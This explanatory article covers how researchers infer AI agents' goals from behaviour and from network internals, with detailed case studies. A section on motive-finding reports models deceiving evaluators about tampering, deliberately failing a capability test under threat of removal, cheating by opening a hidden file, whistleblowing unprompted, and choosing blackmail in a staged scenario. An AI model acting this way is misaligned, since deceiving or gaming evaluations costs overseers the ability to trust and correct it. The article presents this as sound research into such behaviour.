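# Inferring how an AI agent decides from its internal mechanisms

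## What it means to model an agent's decisions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in its situation and chooses an action. Examples include a small neural network that moves a figure around a maze and a large language model that runs commands on a computer. People tend to describe an agent's choices as they would a person's, saying that it wants a coin, believes a door is locked, or plans to fetch the key first. A decision model is a precise account of this kind, which uses beliefs, preferences and a decision rule to describe how the agent gets from its situation to an action.

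A behavioural description models an agent's decisions using only what it does or says in situations researchers choose. An internal account describes the computation in the network that produces those decisions. The two can disagree, and there is a particular reason to expect some disagreement when the agent has learned from reward.

### How reward shapes a policy

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the training program returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that earned reward become more likely. This changes the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, for action $a$, situation $s$ and network parameters $\theta$.

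A simple reward scheme comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, who trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Reaching the shape earned +1 and every other move cost 0.1. Say a half-trained agent stands three moves from the shape. It steps towards the shape half the time and away from it half the time, and takes the shortest path from then on. Stepping towards the shape brings 0.8 in total reward. Stepping away brings 0.6, because the detour costs two extra moves. The value of the agent's situation, meaning the future reward it can expect there, is the average, 0.7. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines the advantage of an action as the value of taking it minus the value of the situation, so the two steps have advantages of +0.1 and −0.1. A basic policy-gradient algorithm then changes the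 parameters in proportion to

$$A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The step towards the shape becomes a little more likely and the step away a little less.

During training, reward multiplies a change to the network's parameters, and the finished network need not represent reward. Alex Turner made this point central to *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens whatever subroutines recognised the trash and went to it, which is different from making the agent want reward. He also predicted that agents trained this way would not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

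Whether that prediction holds is an empirical question, and Turner has since become less sure that it does. In a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he still expects it to hold, but he concedes that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek it. One reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 already come close to wanting to "solve the task" by any means, at least in some coding work. The dispute is unresolved, but both sides can accept the narrower point needed here, that knowing what earned reward in training isn't enough to determine what the trained agent pursues.

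### Beliefs, preferences and a decision rule

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, split an agent's decision into a belief about the current state of its surroundings, a preference structure over possible outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. Their agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal square on a small grid. To estimate its preferences they used inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infers the values or rewards that would explain observed actions. For the decision rule they assumed

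$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta g(s_{a'})}},$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $g$ is how much the agent appears to favour that state. The number $\beta$ sets how strictly choices follow preferences. At zero the agent acts at random, and at large values it nearly always takes the option it favours most.

Distinguishing an agent's information from how it uses that information to choose actions is useful when the agent fails. In three illustrative examples from Okcu and colleagues, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction anyway. Better information about the wall would not obviously have helped. These examples show that this failure can happen, but they don't establish how often it does.

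Brown and Young used a simpler version of the same rule, in which each object has one score and the choice between two objects depends only on the difference between their scores. They trained 108 agents, put each in mazes with pairs of objects it had not encountered together, and ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. When they fitted scores to some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So a few numbers can summarise an agent's choices quite well, even between objects it never had to choose between in training.

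A change in one part of a decision model can offset a change in another. If an agent values one object at 1 and another at 0, with $\beta = 2$, it picks the first 88% of the time. Values of 4 and 0 with $\beta = 0.5$ give the same 88%. The choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in values, so neither factor is identifiable, that is, fixed uniquely by the evidence given the stated assumptions. This ambiguity is harmless, since both versions predict the same choices. Others are more serious, and there are proofs that behaviour can leave an agent's goals underdetermined.

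### Three descriptions of one robot

A hypothetical delivery robot earns reward for touching a parcel. In every training run, it starts from the same charging dock, and the parcel is in the same spot, beside a red door at the east end of the building. After training, the robot drives to the parcel every time.

That record is consistent with an agent that seeks parcels, one that seeks red doors, or one that makes a fixed series of turns wherever the parcel and the door are. Each would have earned full reward, so nothing in training favoured the one the designers had in mind. When an agent like this carries its skills into a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes it to a proxy goal that rewards similar behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

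New layouts can separate the descriptions. Suppose the robot can see the whole building from its dock. It would then head as follows:

| Layout | Seeks parcels | Seeks red doors | Repeats a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: parcel and red door both east | east | east | east |
| Parcel moved west, red door still east | west | east | east |
| Parcel still east, red door now north | east | north | east |
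| Parcel and red door both moved north | north | north | east |
| Parcel west, red door north, nothing east | west | north | east |

Moving only the parcel identifies the parcel-seeker but does not distinguish a door-seeker from a route-repeater. Moving only the red door identifies the door-seeker, and moving both at once identifies the route-repeater. In these counterfactual tests, the tester changes one part of the situation and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Moving both objects distinguishes all three possibilities in a single test, but if the robot stalls, the tester won't know which change stopped it.

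The assumption that the robot can see the parcel also matters. If the parcel is hidden, a robot that seeks parcels may still drive to the red door because it has found parcels there before. An observer could not tell from this behavior alone whether the robot wants to reach the door or expects to find a parcel there.

Real agents show versions of each pattern. When colour and shape were separated in testing, Brown and Young's maze agents tended to follow shape more than colour. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for training agents whose whole policy is a readable decision tree. One of these agents, which behaved much like the route-repeater, trained in a small grid with the goal always in the top right corner. Its tree solved that grid, but reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had not learned to head for the goal, and it got stuck when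 the goal or the lava moved.

Most policies are not readable trees. In an ordinary network, researchers have to work with activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. The three descriptions of the robot make different predictions about these activations. If the robot seeks parcels, some activations should track where the parcel is, and changing them to indicate "north" should send the robot north. If it seeks red doors, the same should hold for the red door's position, and changing any activations that track the parcel should have no effect. If it repeats a route, it needs only something like a count of the distance travelled, and increasing that count should make it turn too early.

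Finding the parcel's position in a robot's activations is only weak evidence that the robot uses it to decide. The camera image contains the parcel, so traces of its position may survive in all three robots, whether or not they use them. The parcel and the red door also always stand together in the training layouts, so a researcher who looks for "parcel position" using only those layouts may have found "red door position" without knowing it.

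An internal finding confirms a behavioural description if the computation that the description implies is there and editing it changes the choice as the description predicts. Suppose testers have moved the parcel around near the dock and concluded that the robot seeks parcels. Researchers then edit the robot's internal signal for the parcel's location so that it indicates north, and the robot turns north although the parcel lies west. This result confirms the description, which would have failed the test if the robot had still turned west.

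A finding refines a description if it adds a condition or component while the description's earlier successful predictions still hold. For example, the edit might work only when the parcel is within ten metres, with a separate signal for red steering the robot when the parcel is farther away. "Seeks parcels" was accurate in the cases the testers had tried, but "seeks parcels within ten metres and otherwise seeks red doors" is better. It also predicts that in a long corridor, the robot will head for a red door if the parcel is more than ten metres away.

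A finding overturns a description if it shows that the choice comes from a different computation, so that the description gives wrong predictions in untested cases. Suppose researchers say the robot "seeks parcels" after watching it only in its training layout. They then find that editing the parcel signal changes nothing, while editing the distance count makes the robot turn early. They should now expect it to drive past a parcel that someone has moved, and they can test this by moving one. Failing to find a parcel signal would be much weaker evidence against the description, since they might have looked in the wrong layer or with the wrong tool.

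### Tools for reading and changing a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from activations, using examples where they know the answer. Okcu and colleagues used probes to detect whether an agent in a grid held the key. In situations held out from training, the probes were 100% accurate before the agent reasoned and 89.5% accurate after. A good score shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the agent uses it.

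To test whether an agent uses information in its activations, researchers make an activation edit, a deliberate change to activations during a run, and see whether the agent's choice changes. Ablation removes information, for instance by setting a group of activations to zero or to their average. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as the difference between their typical values when the agent goes left and when it goes right.

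A decision can be readable from a model's activations but hard to change by editing them. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well, from activations late in the model's reasoning, how committed it was to an action. Yet steering at that site produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random direction of equal size. Replacing the whole stretch of activations with those from another decision raised the rate to 20.8% in the best layer. They note that the information may still play a causal role that their edits missed.

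Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. People can interpret many of these features, but there can be millions, too many to inspect by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline, built by the research group EleutherAI, that uses language models to label them. Each label is based on the inputs that activate the feature most, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that works on one body of text may fail on another.

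A natural language autoencoder describes activations in sentences instead of using a dictionary. One model turns an activation into text, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). A close match doesn't guarantee a true description, and some descriptions contain invented details. In one of Anthropic's examples, the description attributes to a text a phrase about a white jacket that was never in it. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded accuracy. When they applied that reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

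An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the network's internals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes, however, that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader of it could.

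Resampling means returning to a chosen point in the record of an episode, running the model again many times from there, with or without edits to the record, and comparing the outcomes. It suits language-model agents that reason in writing before they act. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models that chose blackmail in a staged scenario. Removing sentences about the model's own survival, along with their later restatements, barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail, even though those sentences looked like the motive. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that a language model acting as judge could not precisely identify the important steps from the text.

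### Four views

Researchers disagree about how to infer an agent's decision model. On the behavioural view, in the tradition of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an agent has whatever goals and beliefs best predict its actions, and researchers find them by testing its behaviour. On the mechanistic view, calling an agent a planner is a claim about its computation, which researchers must establish by finding and editing that computation. Other researchers, drawing on work on maze-solving networks, reject the search for a single goal, because training can leave an agent with several influences on its choices, whose strength varies with the situation. On the joint view, behavioural and internal accounts are equally provisional, and researchers should use each to correct the other.

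## The case for modelling decisions from behaviour

On the behavioural view, a decision model is as good as its predictions of the agent's behaviour. Daniel Dennett's method for making such predictions is the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. For example, a chess computer's opponent can predict many of its moves by asking what a good player would do, but could not in practice predict them by tracing the current through its circuits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) adopts Dennett's principle that an observer may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

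This means researchers can model an agent's decisions without examining its internals, since two networks that would choose alike in every situation have the same decision model, however differently they compute. Researchers also judge internal findings by behaviour. If they edited the delivery robot's parcel signal, they would learn about its decisions only by seeing the robot turn. Behavioural tests also work on commercial models whose developers keep the network private, where outside researchers cannot attach probes.

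An obvious worry is that anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) made this worry precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for an imaginary environment and a goal for which that behaviour would be optimal, and may then treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and pursued that goal. McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such description. Even a machine that flips coins is a perfect agent if any behaviour would achieve its goal. A system usually has many permissible descriptions, and they count this as a strength because they see the stance as the observer's choice.

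We learn almost nothing about an agent from the fact that someone can describe it by its goals. The description is useful to the extent that it improves predictions, and measuring that improvement requires a rule that turns goals into probabilities of actions.

### From choices to utilities

The standard rule, which Okcu and colleagues assumed for their grid agent, makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. Here $U$ is the action's expected utility (utility is how much an agent values an outcome), and $\beta$, often called the rationality parameter, sets how strictly choices follow those values. A negative $\beta$ describes an agent that tends to pick the worse option.

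With two options, only the difference in utility matters:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(U_A-U_B)}}, \qquad \beta(U_A-U_B) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Suppose an agent picks A over B 73% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is 0.99, so if the observer fixes the scale by setting $\beta = 1$, A is worth about 1 more than B. On the same scale, picking A 50% of the time means no difference in value, 88% means a difference of about 2, and 95% means a difference of about 3.

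These numbers do more than relabel the observed choices, because the observer can use them to predict other choices. If the agent also picks B over C 73% of the time, A must be worth about 2 more than C, and the agent should pick A over C 88% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities fits all three results, and the observer has shown that this model of the agent is wrong without examining the network's internals.

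MacDermott and colleagues derive the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random rule consistent with what the observer knows. Of all the rules that reach a given expected utility, the exponential rule is the most random, so it adds no assumption about the agent beyond how well the agent does. Varying $\beta$ covers every level of competence, so the model can describe an agent that pursues a goal but often makes mistakes.

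Inverse reinforcement learning uses the rule in reverse, to infer utilities from actions. In a common version, the observer lists features that might matter to the agent, such as reaching cheese or falling off a cliff, and guesses a weight for each. These weights imply a probability for every action. The observer raises the weight on cheese if the agent reaches it more often than the weights predict, and lowers it if the agent reaches it less often. The adjustments stop when the weights predict each feature as often as the agent encounters it. In tasks with several steps, an action's value includes what the agent can obtain afterwards, so in each round of adjustment the observer calculates values from the last step back to the first.

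### How much a goal explains

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a utility function for any agent, including one that acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure how much assuming a goal helps predict an agent's choices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the average log probability that the best-fitting exponential model assigns to the agent's actual choices, minus the same quantity for random guessing.

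In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. The best fit has $\beta = \ln 2$, which reproduces the 80% exactly, and the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln\tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. Doubling both utilities doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour equally well. This fits the measure's purpose of gauging how unlikely it is that the agent's results are an accident.

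In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, researchers widened the rewarded region from one square to four and computed optimal agents for each version. As the region grew, more ways of behaving did well, so success became weaker evidence of aiming at the reward, and the measure's score for the true reward fell. When the algorithm searched over many possible utility functions instead, the score stayed high. The optimal agents went to the nearest rewarded squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour very well.

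A behaviourist would take this result to show that "seeks the nearest squares" is the better decision model for the situations observed. A mechanist would object that the researchers had computed the agent's actions from the wider reward, so the narrower goal is not what produced them. The two descriptions can predict different actions if someone blocks the nearest squares, and the behaviourist would then revise the model too.

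The score depends on which variables the observer chooses and which situations the record covers. Any agent that acts deterministically gets the maximum score if its goal can be defined as performing exactly the actions it performs, so scoring a language model against its own text would be uninformative. If the observer doesn't measure what the agent actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Nearly identical agents can also score very differently if one early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues grant that reading an agent's algorithm from its network might solve both problems, but in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more tractable.

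*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) draws the harsher conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, based on problems with this definition and with the search for goals inside networks. Someone who follows Dennett can accept much of this, since the observer does choose the variables and the situations. But once those are fixed, anyone can check how well a goal predicts the agent's choices.

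### Separating effort from ability

An agent that fails at a task may lack the goal or the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with the best it could achieve given its own abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{best possible with its abilities} - \text{random}}$$

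Suppose an agent builds two-block towers that average 16 cm high. If random choices would average 15 cm and the agent's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because its average is halfway between the two. An agent that measures less well could build lower towers and still score 1, if they were as high as its skill allowed.

To estimate the denominator, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. It could repeat measurements to reduce the error. They first asked the model to estimate one block's height and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated a builder that made mistakes of that size on every block and stacked the two that seemed tallest.

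Researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions closed only part of the gap.

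The measure also distinguished between models with similar raw performance. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on this fuller task but still scored very high, because they made similar mistakes when they only had to build. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, and broadly matched their willingness to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This consistency is the study's best evidence that the score captures something about the model rather than a quirk of one task.

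A low score can still have more than one explanation. A model might fail to see how the steps combine, although in the logs the models nearly always had the right approach. It might also be pursuing another goal, since developers sometimes train models to be brief and finish promptly, and such a model could be strongly goal-directed towards finishing. Arghal and colleagues also worry about confusing inability with lack of a goal, so they add probes of the network to their behavioural tests.

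### Utilities for language models

Pairwise testing is easy with language models because researchers can ask them which of two outcomes they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare many kinds of outcomes, including a 10% fall in global poverty, and tested whether a single utility function could account for the answers.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes their method as a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the exponential rule. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, as if the model drew a slightly different utility each time someone asked. It chooses whichever outcome draws higher, so

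$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A 73% preference now means that the averages differ by 0.61 of the combined spread. Fitting the model means searching for the averages and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs but need only 200 numbers, so a good fit isn't automatic. A language model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit badly.

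Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became larger and more capable. This supports treating a large model's answers as the product of consistent preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences govern anything besides answers to such questions.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and used their choices to estimate trade-offs, such as how many false alarms a model would accept to avoid a missed case. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. So even without access to an agent's internals, a researcher can learn more from its choices than from asking what it values.

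The exponential rule can also weigh several values against each other. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model of human politeness for this. A speaker has tasted a friend's bad cake and must choose from eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The probability of remark $u$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big[\alpha\,(\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}})\big],$$

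where the three utilities are for informing the friend, pleasing them, and appearing to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness. The parameter $\alpha$ plays the part of $\beta$. The researchers recorded which remarks language models chose for cakes of different quality and inferred the weights $\omega$ from those counts.

The weights changed only partly as their names suggest. Instructing a model to be informative raised its weight on informing. Instructing it to make the friend feel good lowered that weight, but the increase was mainly in the weight on appearances, not the weight on pleasing. On answers the researchers had set aside, the fitted weights had about half the squared error of randomly drawn ones (0.03 against 0.06), but random weights are a weak baseline. Murthy and colleagues also warn that the values in the model come from studies of people and may not be the ones that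 best describe language models.

In a less favourable result, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that language models did not work harder for outcomes they ranked higher. The study ranked outcomes for each of seven models by pairwise choice, which gave coherent utilities, then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. In one version of each prompt, success would bring about an outcome the model ranked high, and in the other an outcome it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which version had produced each text found no reliable difference in quality, though other cues in a prompt did affect it.

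This result counts against a decision model in which one set of utilities drives both answers and effort. Behavioural tests were enough to show that this model fails, but they do not explain why answers and effort diverge.

### Finding motives by changing the situation

Fitted utilities work best when the observer already knows which features of the options to compare. When an agent does something alarming and unexpected, the observer first has to find out which features matter. In *Why Did My Model Do That?* (March 2026), Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated several such cases using only the models' inputs and outputs. They formed hypotheses about motives from the models' written reasoning, then edited the scenario so that each hypothesis predicted a different change in behaviour.

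In one scenario, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files was a legal review revealing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model often added a warning to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing. They then changed the scenario one part at a time:

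| Change to the scenario | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed: the product tracks vehicles, not people | 35% |
| The line about an unsupervised, automated workflow removed | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Company based in Sweden, not Myanmar | 59% |
| Several of these motives removed together | about 3% |

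Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of these single edits, but a third of runs still ended in whistleblowing, so the model's objection to the surveillance was an incomplete explanation. When the researchers changed the recipient and left the surveillance in place, the whistleblowing rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords. It was 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator, who could have acted on the information. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model was protecting recipients with a financial stake more than exposing wrongdoing in general.

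That reading fits the ranking of recipients, but one row of the table is hard to reconcile with it. If protecting investors were the main motive, telling the model that they faced no risk should have cut the rate by more than 11 points. The model may not have treated the reassurance as true, or changing the recipient may have changed more than the financial stake, since a client's conduct is less relevant to an email to a landlord than to a request for investment.

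The model's own explanations were an unreliable guide to the size of each effect. When required to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics, although removing the ethical content had a larger effect. But when asked to rank its motives, it put human rights first. The researchers could use the edits to decide which self-report to trust.

In a second scenario, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was taking a simple maths test when it found a note that the researchers had written to look like it came from an earlier instance of R1. According to the note, that instance had swapped in easy questions so that the evaluators couldn't assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 answered no to a question on the test form about whether it had seen anything suspicious.

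Concern about weapons doesn't seem to fully explain R1's deception, because the rate fell to 7.4% when the note attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee but gave the same reason. In the other models tested, this change at most halved the rate. Greater trust in its own notes probably doesn't explain the drop either, since R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it should act consistently with the earlier instance because they were the same model. When the researchers resampled the reasoning and rejected such sentences each time they appeared, deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%.

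So consistency with its supposed past conduct explained much of R1's deception. The reason for the tampering also mattered, since R1 rarely concealed tampering that the earlier instance had done for fun. Singh and colleagues leave open whether R1 was staying consistent with the earlier action or inferring its own values from it.

The main difficulty with this method is knowing what an edit has changed. In a third scenario, R1 was told that scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would lead its developers to remove the ability, and it often failed on purpose, which looks like self-preservation. Its reasoning suggested that it was unsure whether the user wanted it to fail, so the researchers added a sentence explaining that they wanted to measure its maximum ability. R1 still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs, and its reasoning showed that it had noticed the sentence but given more weight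 to the threat. More thorough edits, designed to keep the threat but make the user's wishes clear, cut deliberate failure from 60.5% to 4.2%. Had the researchers stopped after the first edit, they could easily have attributed the failures to self-preservation.

An edit that removes one cause of a behaviour can also add another. Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, had to find a secret number using unreliable hints and could cheat by opening a file. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation reduced cheating from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages opening the file. Removing the evaluation framing may therefore have reduced cheating by more than the measured 20.3 percentage points.

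Strong causes can hide weaker ones. Moving the email company from Myanmar to Sweden barely affected whistleblowing in the original scenario. After the researchers removed the ethical and legal concerns and a hint that the company was misleading investors, the same move cut whistleblowing from 19% to 3%. Someone who tested each factor only by itself would have wrongly dismissed the country as a factor.

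Singh and colleagues checked their edits using the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation behind the choice. They expect that agreement with probes and other internal tools would make their conclusions much more secure. They also propose a behavioural test, which is to predict how often a model will deceive in combinations of source and reason that nobody has tried. They would have little confidence in their own predictions for DeepSeek V3.2, whose response to each reason depended on who had done the tampering.

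## The case for reading the decision process inside the network: planning in Sokoban

The delivery robot example showed that decision processes which agree in every tested situation can diverge in a new one. On the mechanistic view, this is the main reason to look inside the network, because researchers who know which process is running can predict the divergence.

The best-developed example is a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers first inferred from its behaviour that it plans. Later studies found the plan in its activations and traced much of how the network builds it.

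### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, a network called DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one moment to the next. The memory consists of channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. To update a channel, the network combines the numbers at each square and its neighbours, using the same small table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. The version in the later studies has three layers of 32 channels and makes three passes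 through them, called ticks, before each move.

Guez and colleagues trained the agent by model-free reinforcement learning. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes model-free agents as learning purely by trial and error, without an explicit representation of how their environment works. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will do, and some try out sequences of moves internally before acting. Many definitions of planning require such a model. The DRC agent has no component built to predict the next board, and its training never rewarded it for predicting one, so the claim that it plans was surprising.

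Guez and colleagues avoided having to define planning by taking what they called a behaviourist approach. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra time to compute, and their agent did all three. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels, which it had not seen in training, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of four. When the researchers forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not benefit from the same delay.

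These results make it unlikely that the agent memorised solutions, but it might have learned many rules of thumb about local patterns of walls and boxes. Such rules could transfer to new levels, and they could also work better after the agent stands still, because information would have had time to spread across the board. An agent that relied on these rules would never represent the sequence of moves it was about to make.

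### Reading future moves from activations

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC agent and looked for its plan, which they define as a sequence of future actions. They say that a network causally represents its plan if a simple probe can read the plan from the activations and editing what the probe reads changes the actions to match.

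Their best probe used the activations at one square to predict which way a box would next move from there, if at all. On hard levels, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 86.4 out of 100. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

To test whether the agent used this information, they changed the activations as little as possible while raising the probe's reading for a chosen direction. If the probe has weights $p$ and the activations are $h$, its reading is $p \cdot h$. The smallest change that brings the reading up to a level $\alpha$ gives

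$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,p.$$

They also set the readings for the other directions to zero. These edits sent the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from edits that would have stranded the box, for instance against a wall it later had to leave. So the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end. By that measure the success rate was 82.5%, though three attempts are more likely to succeed than one.

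A similar probe for the agent's own movements had a fairly good F1 score of 72.3, but editing the network's activations along it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% on the more lenient measure. Someone who used only the probes would have concluded that the agent had two similarly important plans, one for the boxes and one for its own movements.

### Why the agent walks in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so an observer might conclude that the circling was a mistake.

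The researchers suspected that the agent circled to gain time to compute. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most damage. Plans were also worse when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51% for the box probe, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. The two distributions overlap, so some circles may be accidents.

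In further tests, forcing the agent to stand still for its first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The retrained agent replaced many of its circles with standing still, and the total time it spent circling or standing still stayed about the same.

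A behaviourist could have run all these timing tests without looking inside the network, and would probably have concluded that the agent circles to gain time. The probe shows that the plan gets longer and more accurate during that time. It also helps explain the benefit of thinking time that Guez and colleagues found. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

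### Plans square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) addressed the rules-of-thumb explanation. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Requiring the agent to evaluate its plans makes this a stricter test than causal representation.

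The researchers trained their own DRC agent, then trained probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at one square. Control probes trained on the board itself did far worse, so the agent's network had computed something that a simple probe could not work out from the board. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square.

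When drawn as arrows on the board, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once, which resembles bidirectional search. In one example, the arrows first followed a short, blocked route, then switched to a longer one. Bush and colleagues interpreted such cases as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. This was their weakest evidence, because the examples were selected and a change of route does not by itself show what caused it.

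The evidence for influence was stronger. They built levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short or a long route, and the agent normally chose the short one. They then added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with randomly initialised probes.

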